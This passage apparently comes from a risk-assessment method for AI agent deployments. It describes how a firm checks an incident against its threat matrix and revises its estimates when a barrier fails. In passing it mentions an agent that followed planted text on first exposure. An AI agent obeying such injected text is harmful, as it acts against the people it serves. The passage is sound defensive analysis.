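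The firm should then find the incident's path in its matrix. If the path is missing, the list or the tracing has a gap, and other paths from the same source are probably missing too. If the path is there but ranked low, the incident is evidence about whichever term was wrong. One agent following the text on its first exposure is weak evidence about F, but the firm should retest a barrier it had given a G of 0.05 if that barrier failed on the first real attempt.
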